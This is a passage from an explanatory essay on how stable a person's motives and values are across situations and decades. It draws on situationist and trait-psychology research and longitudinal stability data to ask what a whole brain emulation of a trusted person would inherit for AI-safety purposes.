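# How stable one person's motives and values are, and what an emulated person would inherit

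## What an emulated person is and what "one stable core" could mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Scientists would record how the brain's nerve cells (neurons) behave, map the connections between them, and use both to build a model that runs on computers. A human emulation would be a software copy of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one yet, or even a faithful emulation of a worm.

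Interest in emulating people comes partly from medicine and neuroscience and partly from AI safety. The hope in AI safety is that a copied person would be a digital mind whose motives people already understand. This depends on each person having a motivational core, meaning a set of values, motives and concerns that stays the same across situations and years and steers what the person does. Psychologists have debated similar claims about living people for decades, so we can study the question before the technology exists.

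### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches its target's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Likewise, the diary model would reproduce the motives the writer professed, while an emulation would have the motives that actually moved the writer, including any the writer never admitted or noticed.

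The field is at an early stage by that standard. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped in full detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the closest thing to a complete human model ran at Fudan University in 2024. It simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors and covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. Its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells.

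Work on flies is much further along. In September 2026 scientists at Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. Enthusiasts soon appeared to have the map playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strong or fast each one is. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an earlier model, with about 140,000 neurons, that steers a virtual body towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The company says the model largely lacks hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger, whereas a real fly responds differently to the same taste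 depending on whether it has eaten. A copy like that would look steadier than its original because it lacks the machinery that makes one animal act differently at different times.

The term "digital twin" can mislead here. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This kind of imaging cannot pick out individual neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense above, not a copy of any participant.

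In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, predicts that human emulation will arrive only after AI that matches people in general ability. It also notes that most existing models freeze the connections between neurons, so they cannot learn. The memo argues that if engineers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the copy might be "recognizably similar but with altered learning, emotional regulation, and personality". This engineering risk is serious, but it is separate from the psychological problem, which would remain even if the copy were perfect.

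### Why a copied person might be safer

*Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts the safety argument from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People have a lot of experience of understanding human minds, so they might find an emulation easier to read than other AI, and catch unintended behaviour sooner. An emulation of an entire brain would also probably have motives like those of the original, whereas it is unclear whether a newly built system has goals at all, or what they are. One contributor to a 2011 mailing-list thread, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary*, described the appeal modestly, calling human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor". The proposal that most often follows is to pick people whom others already trust, copy them, and run the copies during a dangerous period of AI development.

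Some versions require very little. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* includes the hypothesis that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. Even that much care would have to persist after the copying, in a setting no human has lived in. 80,000 Hours itself doubts that human motives would survive there unchanged, and adds that people can be selfish and cruel.

The argument assumes that a person has one set of motives, and that it is known and lasting. If a person has several sets, the people who chose the candidate may have seen only some of them. If motives change over time, knowing them today gives limited assurance about a copy that runs for decades. Commenters on the LessWrong post *A world of competing human emulations* have disagreed about how lasting motives are. One held that a mind becomes much more stable once it matures, and another that preferences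 still change over decades. Would an unedited copy of an ordinary person have one motivational core, or a range of motives that changes with context?

### Five things "stable" can mean

The phrase "one stable core" covers several claims, and some can be true of a person while others are false. Ruth, an invented example, is a 35-year-old hospital pharmacist. When a doctor prescribes a dangerous dose, she calls the ward and argues until the doctor changes it. When she eats with her parents, she doesn't challenge her father's wilder opinions.

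If "stable" means acting the same everywhere, Ruth is not stable, and hardly anyone is. No one in the debate seriously disputes this.

A weaker claim is that people keep their rank relative to others from one kind of situation to another, which psychologists call cross-situational consistency. Everyone can be quieter at a funeral than at a party, as long as the more talkative people at one are also the more talkative at the other. Ruth doesn't meet this standard either if she is the most outspoken of her colleagues and one of the least outspoken among her relatives.

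At 55, she is still the most outspoken pharmacist in the building and still silent at family dinners. She has kept her place within each setting over the years, which is called rank-order stability. Lasting individual differences do not require anything as complex as a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical fruit flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and that each fly keeps its bias for days. We wouldn't infer from this bias that a fly values turning left, and we should be just as cautious about inferring people's motives from their habits.

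Ruth also varies in a regular way. She speaks up when a patient is at risk and stays quiet when only an opinion is at stake. Someone who knew this if-then profile could predict her well, while someone who knew only how outspoken she is on average would be wrong about her in both situations.

Last, her values might stay the same while her behaviour changes. Perhaps she cares about not hurting people, which makes her loud on the telephone and quiet at dinner. Her values could also change without any visible sign. Suppose that at 35 Ruth argues for the patient's sake, and that by 55 she argues because the hospital would dismiss her for missing an error. An observer would record the same telephone calls in both decades. A copy of the younger Ruth would presumably keep making them, but a copy of the older one, which no hospital can dismiss, might stop. The safety argument depends most on the stability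 of her values, which is the hardest of the five kinds to observe from outside.

### How psychologists measure it

Most of the evidence comes as correlations, so it helps to understand what a correlation measures. Suppose an observer counts how many times in a month each of five colleagues openly disagrees with somebody at work, and how many times among relatives.

| | At work | Among relatives |
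|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 |
| Carl | 6 | 4 |
| Dina | 8 | 7 |
| Ruth | 10 | 3 |

The averages are 6 at work and 4 among relatives. For each person, take the distance from the average in each setting and multiply the two distances. Anna is 4 below and 3 below, which gives +12. Ruth is 4 above and 1 below, which gives −4. The five products add up to 12. Dividing by a measure of how spread out the two columns are gives the correlation coefficient, written r:

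r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 12 / √(40 × 20) ≈ 0.42

Here x and y are a person's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of those scores, and Σ means "add up over everyone". The coefficient runs from −1 to +1. At +1, a person's standing in one setting fixes their standing in the other. At 0, it doesn't help a straight-line prediction. At −1, the order of people in one setting is reversed in the other.

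Squaring r gives the shared variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how much scores differ. With r at 0.42, the square is 0.18, so the best straight-line prediction from work scores accounts for 18% of the variance in scores among relatives. In a large population with bell-curve scores and the same r, a person who is above average in one setting would be above average in the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both figures describe the same correlation, and part of the long debate over personality is about which one to emphasize.

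A correlation also describes a group and can be badly wrong about one of its members. Without Ruth, r among the other four rises to 0.88. Anyone proposing to copy one person needs to know whether that person is like Dina, who is outspoken wherever she goes, or like Ruth, and the group's correlation doesn't show this.

The same arithmetic works across time, but a high correlation does not mean that people have stayed the same. Suppose that twenty years later each of the five disagrees at work two more times a month than before. Everyone has kept their place and the correlation between the two dates is 1, but all five have changed. This is a mean-level change, meaning a rise or fall in the group's average. Conversely, if only Anna and Ruth swapped scores, the average would stay at 6 but r would fall to −0.6. Someone who trusted Ruth in one decade and runs her copy in another wants to know whether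 she is still like her former self. High rank-order stability does not show that, because it only compares her with people who may have changed in the same direction.

Finally, people differ from one another, and each person also varies from one occasion to the next. The ten scores in the table have a total variance of 7.0. Of this, 4.2 is between-person variance, the differences among the five people's own averages. The other 2.8 is within-person variance, the movement of each person around their own average, and Ruth alone accounts for seven-eighths of it. Psychologists use "trait" for a lasting tendency on which people differ, and "state" for how someone feels, thinks or acts at one moment, scored on the same scale. Averaging many of a person's states, which they call aggregation, cancels out the effects of single occasions and gives a good estimate of the person's usual level. This makes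 averages predictable, but the next single act may still be hard to predict, and a single act by a powerful emulation could matter a great deal. A thousand copies of Ruth would start with no between-person variance. Any differences that later appeared among them would have to come from their circumstances and from the range of behaviour she already had.

### Four views of the same table

Psychologists and philosophers have given four broad answers to what lasts in a person. Situationists hold that circumstances explain behaviour better than broad traits do, and would cite the 82% that the work scores fail to predict. Trait theorists hold that people have different lasting tendencies that show up over enough occasions, and would cite Anna and Dina, who are near the bottom and the top of both columns. Interactionists hold that the way a person varies is stable, so they would see Ruth's drop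 from 10 to 3 as part of her character and think it would probably recur next month. The fourth view is that one person has several self-states, which are recurring bundles of feelings, goals, memories and self-image that are active at some times and not at others. People who hold this view would ask whether Ruth wants the same things on the telephone as she does at her father's table.

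## The situationist view that behaviour depends mostly on circumstances

A situationist would explain why Ruth argues with doctors but keeps quiet at her father's table mostly by describing the two settings. Nearly any pharmacist would object to a dose that could kill someone, and plenty of grown children let a parent's wild opinion pass. On this view, you can predict what Ruth will do tomorrow better from where she will be than from what kind of person she is.

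The philosopher John Doris gives one of the fullest defences of this view in *Lack of Character* (2002). The book starts from experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on whether people helped or harmed each other, and its chapter *Character and Consistency* develops a theory from them. On this theory, behaviour across a population varies more because situations differ than because people do, so the safest guess about anyone is usually that they will do what most people would do in the same situation. People are also less consistent than words like "honest" or "shy" lead us to expect, and a minor change of circumstances can disrupt what consistency they have. Good and bad dispositions also coexist in the same person. Doris does not deny that individuals differ, and says he knows of no situationist who thinks circumstances determine behaviour almost completely.

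If the situationist view is right, it is a problem for the plan to copy a trusted person. The people who trust that person have mostly seen them in a few settings, and those settings may explain much of the candidate's good behaviour.

### From cheating schoolchildren to a ceiling of 0.30

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren by giving them chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would find out. According to *Character and Consistency*, the children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations, and Hartshorne and May concluded in 1928 that honesty was "a function of the situation" and not an "inner entity". Psychologists of the time had expected the most honest children in one test to be the most honest in the rest.

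Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who Cheats*, conclude that adolescents' dishonesty is more spontaneous and less predictable than earlier researchers thought, and that situations probably shape it. But they were trying to predict cheating from background characteristics, which are a poor stand-in for a teenager's character.

Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of 51 boys at a summer camp found little consistency in how outgoing each boy was across situations. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes how Newcomb collected daily records of the boys' behaviour in 21 situations, such as how much of the time each boy talked at table and how often he played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, which means that differences between the boys in one situation accounted for only about 2% of the variance in another. The result shocked Newcomb, who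 eventually switched to social psychology.

Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) turned findings like these into a general attack on trait theories. Mischel argued that these theories need people to be substantially consistent, and that nobody had shown that they were. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that kept turning up when researchers compared a questionnaire score with almost anything other than another questionnaire. According to Funder's *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009), the psychologist Richard Nisbett raised this ceiling to 0.40 in 1980. At 0.30, a trait score accounts for 9% of the variance in behaviour, and at 0.40 it accounts for 16%. With a correlation of 0.30, about 60% of people who score above average on the questionnaire would be above average in the behaviour.

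Anyone who hopes to use a personality test to screen candidates for copying should take seriously Mischel's criticism of psychologists' reliance on questionnaires. Even Funder, who thinks trait psychologists have won the wider argument, agrees that Mischel had a point.

Traits explain at most 9% of the variance in behaviour, but this does not show that situations have a large effect, because the other 91% also includes measurement error, luck and each person's own way of reacting. To show that circumstances matter, researchers have to change them and measure what happens.

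### Hurried seminarians and a found coin

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite (a temple official) walk past a robbed and beaten man and a Samaritan stops to help. Their subjects, students at Princeton Theological Seminary, first filled in questionnaires about their religion. They later came back one at a time and were told to give a short talk in the building next door, either on the parable or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates.

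An assistant then told each student that there was plenty of time, that people were ready for him, or that he was already late. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the experimenters and scored how much help each student gave, without knowing which instructions the student had heard.

Forty students gave usable results, and 16 of them offered some kind of help. The published percentages and averages also reveal the size of each group:

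| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| There are a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| They are ready for you | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| You are late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Students assigned the parable still helped more often than those assigned the careers talk, 53% against 29%. Darley and Batson treated this gap as too small to count. With only 40 people, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in eight, so the study is weak evidence that the topic has no effect. The hurry result is also less solid than its fame suggests, because two more helpers among the ten late students would have raised their rate from 10% to 30%.

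None of the questionnaire measures predicted who would stop, which is the result situationists like best. The measures did predict how people helped. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to refuse to leave the supposed victim, insisting on coffee or on talking about Christ. Students who saw religion as a search for meaning tended to listen when he said he was fine. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation controls the instant decision to stop, whereas deciding how to help leaves time for personality to show. The idea is interesting, but Darley and Batson based it on 16 people and thought of it after seeing the data.

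Hurry correlated −0.37 with whether a student helped, which accounts for about 14% of the variance. Critics of trait theory had treated correlations of this size as too small to support it. Funder argues more generally that traits with correlations in this range predict behaviour about as well as the situations in some of the best-known demonstrations of situational influence. A correlation of 0.37 therefore can't be dismissed as too small to matter for honesty but accepted as important for hurry.

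The study's reputation rests largely on the original forty students. Clark (2012) was still asking on a mailing list for psychology teachers whether anyone had replicated it and what they had found.

The other famous helping experiment had a more startling result but has held up less well. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin arranged for some people using a public telephone to find a dime in the coin return slot. Shortly afterwards a stranger dropped an armful of papers nearby. 88% of those who had found a dime helped pick them up, compared with 4% of those who had not. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) said the finding would have important implications "if replicated".

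Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes problems in reproducing the dime result, but adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. In 1975 Levin and Isen reported a follow-up in which people who found a dime were more likely to post an apparently lost letter. Weyant and Clark failed to reproduce that result a year later, according to *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications. Good moods may well make people more helpful, but finding a dime is unlikely to raise the share of people who help from 4% to 88%.

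Experiments on helping, with more than 46,000 participants in total, show that encouraging circumstances raise the rate of helping and discouraging ones lower it. People in the same circumstances still differed, with many helping in discouraging ones and many failing to help in encouraging ones.

The hurry also differs from the coin because a late student has a reason to keep walking, since somebody is waiting, while finding a coin in a slot gives nobody a reason to pick up a stranger's papers. In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano argues that the effects most troubling for our picture of ourselves, in which something trivial and irrelevant steers behaviour, replicate poorly or not at all. The influences that hold up look more like reasons. Alfano reports that eight features of situations, including whether there is a job to do, a chance to deceive or a potential partner in the room,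 explain 24 to 74% of the variance in behaviour, compared with 3 to 18% for the main personality traits.

Situationists can fairly claim those figures as support, but the figures also make people's behaviour easier to understand. If a copied person behaves differently in a new setting because it gives them new reasons, someone who knew what the original cared about would have a decent chance of predicting the change, whereas nobody could predict the combined effect of many trivial influences, such as finding a stray coin.

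### From the experiments to local traits

From the late 1990s Gilbert Harman and Doris used these studies against virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that builds morality on admirable traits of character. They also drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison study. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who has a trait will act on it, with a probability well above chance, when the situation calls for it. A virtue has to meet a higher standard and show itself across varied situations, including ones that make it hard.
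2. So if most people were compassionate, most people would help someone in need whether or not they were late or had just found some change.
3. Careful observation shows that most people do not behave in this way.
4. Most people are therefore not compassionate in this sense, and other virtues and vices will probably turn out the same.
5. Theories that explain what people do by their virtues and vices are therefore in trouble.

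Most people behaved well in some versions of the experiments, so the third step depends on more than bad behaviour. Harman and Doris were worried by how little it took to move people between good and bad behaviour. Their conclusion concerns most people, and Doris allowed that a few could be thoroughly virtuous or vicious. Harman went further and wondered whether character exists at all, though he later qualified the remark.

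Doris argues that most people instead have a collection of local traits, which are stable dispositions tied to narrow kinds of situation, such as being honest in exams taken with friends. A person with that trait might also, quite reliably, cheat in exams among strangers and lie on expenses forms. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, gives another example from the debate, in which courage in general is replaced by something like courage when sailing in rough weather. Situationists of this kind accept that people are stable over time but doubt that they are stable from one kind of situation to another.

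This also explains why our friends seem so consistent. Most people face the same few situations repeatedly, and we see even those close to us on a limited range of occasions, so their regular behaviour may come from regular circumstances. Ruth could have been dependable for twenty years largely because conditions at the hospital were steady. An emulation would lose the hospital, the colleagues and the family dinners at once, and there might be nothing left to trigger the local traits that depended on them.

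Doris is particularly doubtful that good qualities come in sets. He thinks conflicting traits often appear even within one area of life, so a candidate's scrupulous honesty at work would tell us little about whether they are kind there. Consistency doesn't guarantee goodness either, since a Nazi who cannot be bribed to spare Jews has a kind of integrity.

### Did the experiments test character at all?

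Each of the forty seminarians walked through the alley only once. The study can therefore show that hurry changes how many of them stop, but not that any one of them is inconsistent, because nobody watched the same student both in a hurry and not in a hurry. The coin experiment has the same weakness. The studies from the 1920s don't, because Newcomb's observers followed the same boys from one situation to the next, and Hartshorne and May tested the same children more than once. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors*, argues that the social psychologists' evidence does not refute the existence of character traits.

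Critics also reply that the subjects of those studies may not have seen the situation as the researchers did. A boy who pockets a coin he has found may believe that finders are keepers, in which case he has not been dishonest by his own standards. Rachana Kamtekar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, argues that a person's consistency depends on their own values, goals and plans, so behaviour that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person. Darley and Batson's interviews give this some support. Almost all the hurried students said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but several had not seen it that way as they passed. Others arrived looking anxious, and seem to have been torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter who was relying on them. Darley and Batson attributed their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness".

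The problem with this reply is that if every lapse counts as consistent once we understand the person properly, no behaviour could ever show that someone lacks a trait. Alfano accuses many defenders of virtue of retreating in this way when they could have pointed out that the experiments were unreliable.

Mischel describes a study of "college conscientiousness" that was fairer to its subjects because undergraduates from their own community had first said which behaviours and settings mattered. The students still varied a great deal from one kind of situation to another, but behaved steadily within each kind over the term. This is roughly what the theory of local traits predicts, and it suggests that misreading the subjects explains only part of the inconsistency.

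Other critics accept that situations matter and ask what people think and feel in them. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, subjects heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying out in pain. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. John Sabini and Maury Silver think the main cause in cases like this is fear of embarrassment, which people underestimate in themselves. That fear is a motive, though not a virtue, and a person could have it in many situations and for years. An observer who saw the person only when they were alone would not discover it.

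Bystanders may also help more often outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, and somebody stepped in about 91% of the time. On average, though, the recordings showed 16 bystanders, fewer than four of whom intervened.

The philosopher Christian Miller, who has studied these experiments for years, takes a middle position. In Wake Forest Magazine's *Q & A with Christian Miller*, he says the studies suggest that many people are not compassionate. He also thinks that many people have a broad helping trait, which strongly inclines them to help when something activates it, such as a good mood. Miller (2023) calls this mixed character, and argues that psychology has shown the traditional grades between virtue and vice to be too simple. A mixed trait applies across many kinds of situation, as a virtue would,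 but it combines good dispositions with bad ones. For example, the same person might be eager to relieve a friend's distress and equally eager to avoid looking foolish in front of strangers.

On Miller's view, the variation in the experiments comes partly from within the person. Bates and Kleingeld's *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism* offers a gloomier version of this idea, in which the results fit common, broad vices like laziness, cowardice and selfishness. It is hard to tell these accounts apart from Doris's by counting who stopped in an alley, because they all allow that most people will help on some occasions and not on others. But they have different implications for a copy. If Ruth has only local traits, her behaviour in an entirely new setting is almost impossible to predict. If she has a mixed trait, we should expect the same generosity and fear of embarrassment there, provided something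 triggers them.

Virtue ethicists most often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Plato and Aristotle both thought so, and an ideal can be worth pursuing even if few people reach it. This may well defend Aristotle's view, but it does nothing to reassure someone who wants to copy an ordinary person, because it concedes that ordinary people are not reliably good. It might help those who plan to copy an exceptional person, if they could recognise one. To do that, they would need to know how the candidate behaves when late, frightened or embarrassed, which most admirers never see.

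### What Mischel said he had meant

Mischel spent much of his later career explaining that he was not the situationist people took him for. In 1973 he complained that many readers thought he had denied in his book that people are at all consistent or differ in ways that matter, and had attributed behaviour mainly to situations. He thought it was wasteful to argue over whether the person or the situation mattered more, and in 2004 he described the long fight over that question as futile. He also recalled a student bursting into his office to tell him that "Mischel" was the correct answer to a state licensing exam question about which psychologist does not believe in personality.

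He still believed that broad traits were too crude to capture how finely people distinguish between situations. He said that if "personality" meant a list of adjectives with no mention of circumstances, the examiners could leave their question as it was. He wrote that his main message in 1968 had been that psychologists must include the situation in their description of a person, and he later built an interactionist theory on that idea.

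## The trait view that people differ in lasting ways

Ruth's silence at her father's table does not contradict the trait view, because trait theorists look for lasting differences between people across many occasions. Funder notes in his textbook that the same data often show both change and consistency.

Most of the research deals with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Neuroticism scored in reverse is called emotional stability. *Personality Trait Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, 2021) defines traits as fairly enduring patterns of thoughts, feelings, strivings and behaviours that set people apart from each other. Since the definition includes strivings, lasting traits would be some evidence for a lasting motivational core. But a questionnaire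 item about paying attention to detail measures a person's habits more than what the person wants.

### What a correlation of 0.30 is worth

Mischel's ceiling of 0.30 looks low because its square, the share of variance explained, is only 9%. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer asked how large the best-known effects of situations would look on the same scale. Social psychologists at the time usually reported whether two groups differed by more than chance would allow, which doesn't show how strong the effect was. An experiment can be converted into a correlation by giving each subject one number for their condition and another for what they did, then applying the ordinary formula for r. For the seminarians, scoring the three levels of hurry as 1, 2 and 3, and help as 1 and no help as 0, gives the figure of −0.37. Funder and Ozer converted classic experiments on bystanders, on obedience and on how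 far people come to believe a lie after telling it for money. The results fell between roughly 0.36 and 0.42, ignoring the sign. Situationists had been dismissing traits because of correlations about as large as those from some of their own best-known experiments.

Some situational effects are larger. In Latané and Rodin's experiment with the crash next door, the gap between 70% and 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 if the groups were the same size. The size of such an effect also depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions, so Funder and Ozer's comparison can't show that traits and situations matter equally.

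When behaviour has several causes, a single cause will rarely correlate with it much above 0.4. If six independent influences contribute equally to whether someone stops to help, each accounts for a sixth of the variance, so each correlates √(1/6), or about 0.41, with the act. Funder cites reasoning of this kind in support of this view.

Funder adds that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 give correct either/or predictions 65 to 70% of the time. These rates apply when the prediction and the act are both yes-or-no and both split evenly, in which case the success rate is 0.5 + r/2. If both are matters of degree and follow a bell curve, the success rate for predicting who will be above average is 60% at 0.30 and 63% at 0.40. A hospital hiring a hundred pharmacists would gain a good deal from odds like these, and more than someone choosing a single person to copy.

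Psychology textbooks often say that people overrate character and underrate circumstances. Funder doubts this, because if we underrated circumstances, small changes at home or in the classroom would keep working better than we expected. Instead, large government programmes more often disappoint. This is a fair impression, but it is not a measurement.

Doris could accept much of this and say that the traits are local. Funder replies that narrower traits predict better but explain less. Someone who hears Ruth argue on the telephone and concludes that she tends to argue on the telephone has learned almost nothing, but someone who concludes that she is conscientious in general can predict that she also pays her bills on time. That prediction is worth making because it could be wrong. Funder illustrates the problem with narrow traits using the psychologist Albert Bandura's joke about a golfer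 with separate selves for driving, the fairway, sand traps and putting. Anyone hoping to forecast a copy's conduct in new settings needs broad traits to exist, but that is not evidence that they do.

### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists had looked for consistency in units that were too small, such as single acts. A pupil's total exam mark is a decent guide to how they will do next time, even though their answer to one question doesn't predict their answer to another very well. Epstein had students keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour over several weeks, and also used reports from observers. The correlation between one day and another was mostly below 0.30. When he compared each person's average over the odd-numbered days with their average over the even-numbered ones, the correlation rose with the number of days, often reaching about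 0.80 when each average covered about two weeks of days.

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for the size of this gain. In it, each act's score is the sum of the person's usual level and a deviation specific to that occasion. The scores are scaled so that a single act has a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between any two acts by the same people. Two acts share only the usual level, so the usual level has variance r and the deviation has variance 1 − r.

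Now average k acts. The usual level is the same in all of them and keeps its variance of r. The deviations are independent and partly cancel, so their variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. An average of k other acts shares only the usual level with the first average. The correlation between the two averages is therefore the shared variance divided by the total:

r_k = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

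If two single acts correlate 0.20, averages of 10 acts correlate 0.71 and averages of 20 acts correlate 0.83. The last column of the table shows how well each average predicts one further act.

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
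| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The correlation between single situations at Newcomb's summer camp was only 0.14, but the formula implies that a boy's average over all 21 situations would correlate about 0.77 with his average over 21 more of the same sort.

The formula assumes that the occasions are interchangeable and linked only by the person's usual level, which isn't true of daily life. Ruth will spend her next twenty working days at the same hospital, so an average over them would predict her following twenty working days very well and her family dinners badly. Epstein's students likewise spent the odd and even days in much the same places. A high correlation between such averages fits Doris's local traits as well as broad ones. Averaging over many kinds of situation, as in the camp example, is the better test of a broad trait.

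The bottom row of the table shows the limit on predicting a single act, however much we observe a person. Even if we knew someone's usual level perfectly, it would correlate only √r with a single act, because each act also deviates from that level. When r is 0.20, √r is about 0.45, so the usual level accounts for 20% of the variance in any one act. This partly helps the trait theorists, since a questionnaire that correlates 0.30 with such an act has reached two-thirds of the maximum. It also means that a trait predicts someone's usual conduct far better than it predicts one decisive choice.

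A selection panel might choose someone two standard deviations above average in honesty, which is higher than about 98% of people. Assuming bell curves throughout and the same correlation of 0.45, this candidate would give in about 0.2% of the time to a mild temptation that one person in twenty gives in to, and about 16% of the time to a temptation that half of all people give in to. Careful selection therefore cuts the first risk by a factor of more than twenty but the second only by a factor of three.

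### How long people keep their places

For years the standard summary of rank-order stability was Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000). They gathered 3,217 correlations between early and later scores from 152 studies and adjusted them to a common gap of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70. People's rankings relative to one another seemed to keep getting more stable well into middle age.

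Newer data put the plateau in stability earlier. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) covers studies published from 2005 onwards, with 189 samples and 178,503 people for rank order. Stability again rose through early life, but it levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a rise after 25. Broad traits were more stable than the narrower ones that make them up. On the older figures, anyone looking for a person likely to stay the same would have been clearly safer choosing a 50-year-old than a 30-year-old, but on the newer ones age hardly matters after 25. Researchers still disagree about later life. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues examined this in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022) because several studies had found that stability declines in old age and a more careful one had not.

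The correlation between people's earlier and later trait scores falls as the time between tests grows. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training* reports an average correlation of about 0.68 over three years and 0.56 over six. Bleidorn and colleagues put the usual range at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years.

Part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaires, because people answer the same items a little differently from one week to the next. If each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between people, then an observed correlation of 0.56 corresponds to a true one of 0.70. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, applies this correction to James Conley's older compilation and arrives at a stability of 0.98 per year. That compounds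 to 0.55 over thirty years and 0.40 over forty-five. With a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlations should then be about 0.44 and 0.32.

A few research teams have waited long enough to check. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, summarise several such studies and add one of their own:

| Who they were at first | Gap | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
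| Middle-aged men, 99 of whom took the test again | 30 years | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Hawaiian schoolchildren whose teachers rated them, 799 followed up | About 40 years | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates aged about 22 | About 45 years | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Children aged 5 to 7 | About 50 years | 0.16 to 0.38 |
| Scottish pupils aged about 14, 174 followed up | 63 years | None significant |

Rodica Damian's team followed Americans from about age 16 to about 66. Citing that work, Bleidorn and colleagues report stabilities of around 0.2 over the longest intervals. With a stability of 0.25, a teenager who was more conscientious than average would have about a 58% chance of being above average half a century later.

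The Scottish study covers the longest span. In 1950 teachers rated 1,208 children on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. At 77, the survivors who agreed to take part rated themselves on the same six and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. No characteristic showed significant stability in the simple correlations. A model that allowed for differences between the teachers and the later raters found significant stability for moods and nearly significant stability for conscientiousness. With 174 people, the study would usually have missed a true correlation much below 0.15. The participants had also been more dependable than average at school, and a narrower range of people tends to lower a correlation. So the stability over those 63 years was probably low, though it may not have been zero. The teachers' ratings were still informative,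 since in the original group each extra standard deviation of dependability at 14 went with a death rate about 23% lower up to the age of 66.

Most of these studies began with children or people barely out of their teens, so they are a harsher test of stability than the case of a copied adult requires. The men in the first row were already middle-aged and kept their rank relative to one another better than the people in the other studies, but individuals could still move a good deal in rank over thirty years.

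### How the average person changes

Young adults tend to become more conscientious, more agreeable and more emotionally stable, a pattern that Bleidorn and colleagues call the maturity principle. The medical students' average agreeableness rose by a large amount, 0.72 standard deviations, over six years. The correlation between their first and last scores was 0.50, so many students also changed rank within the group.

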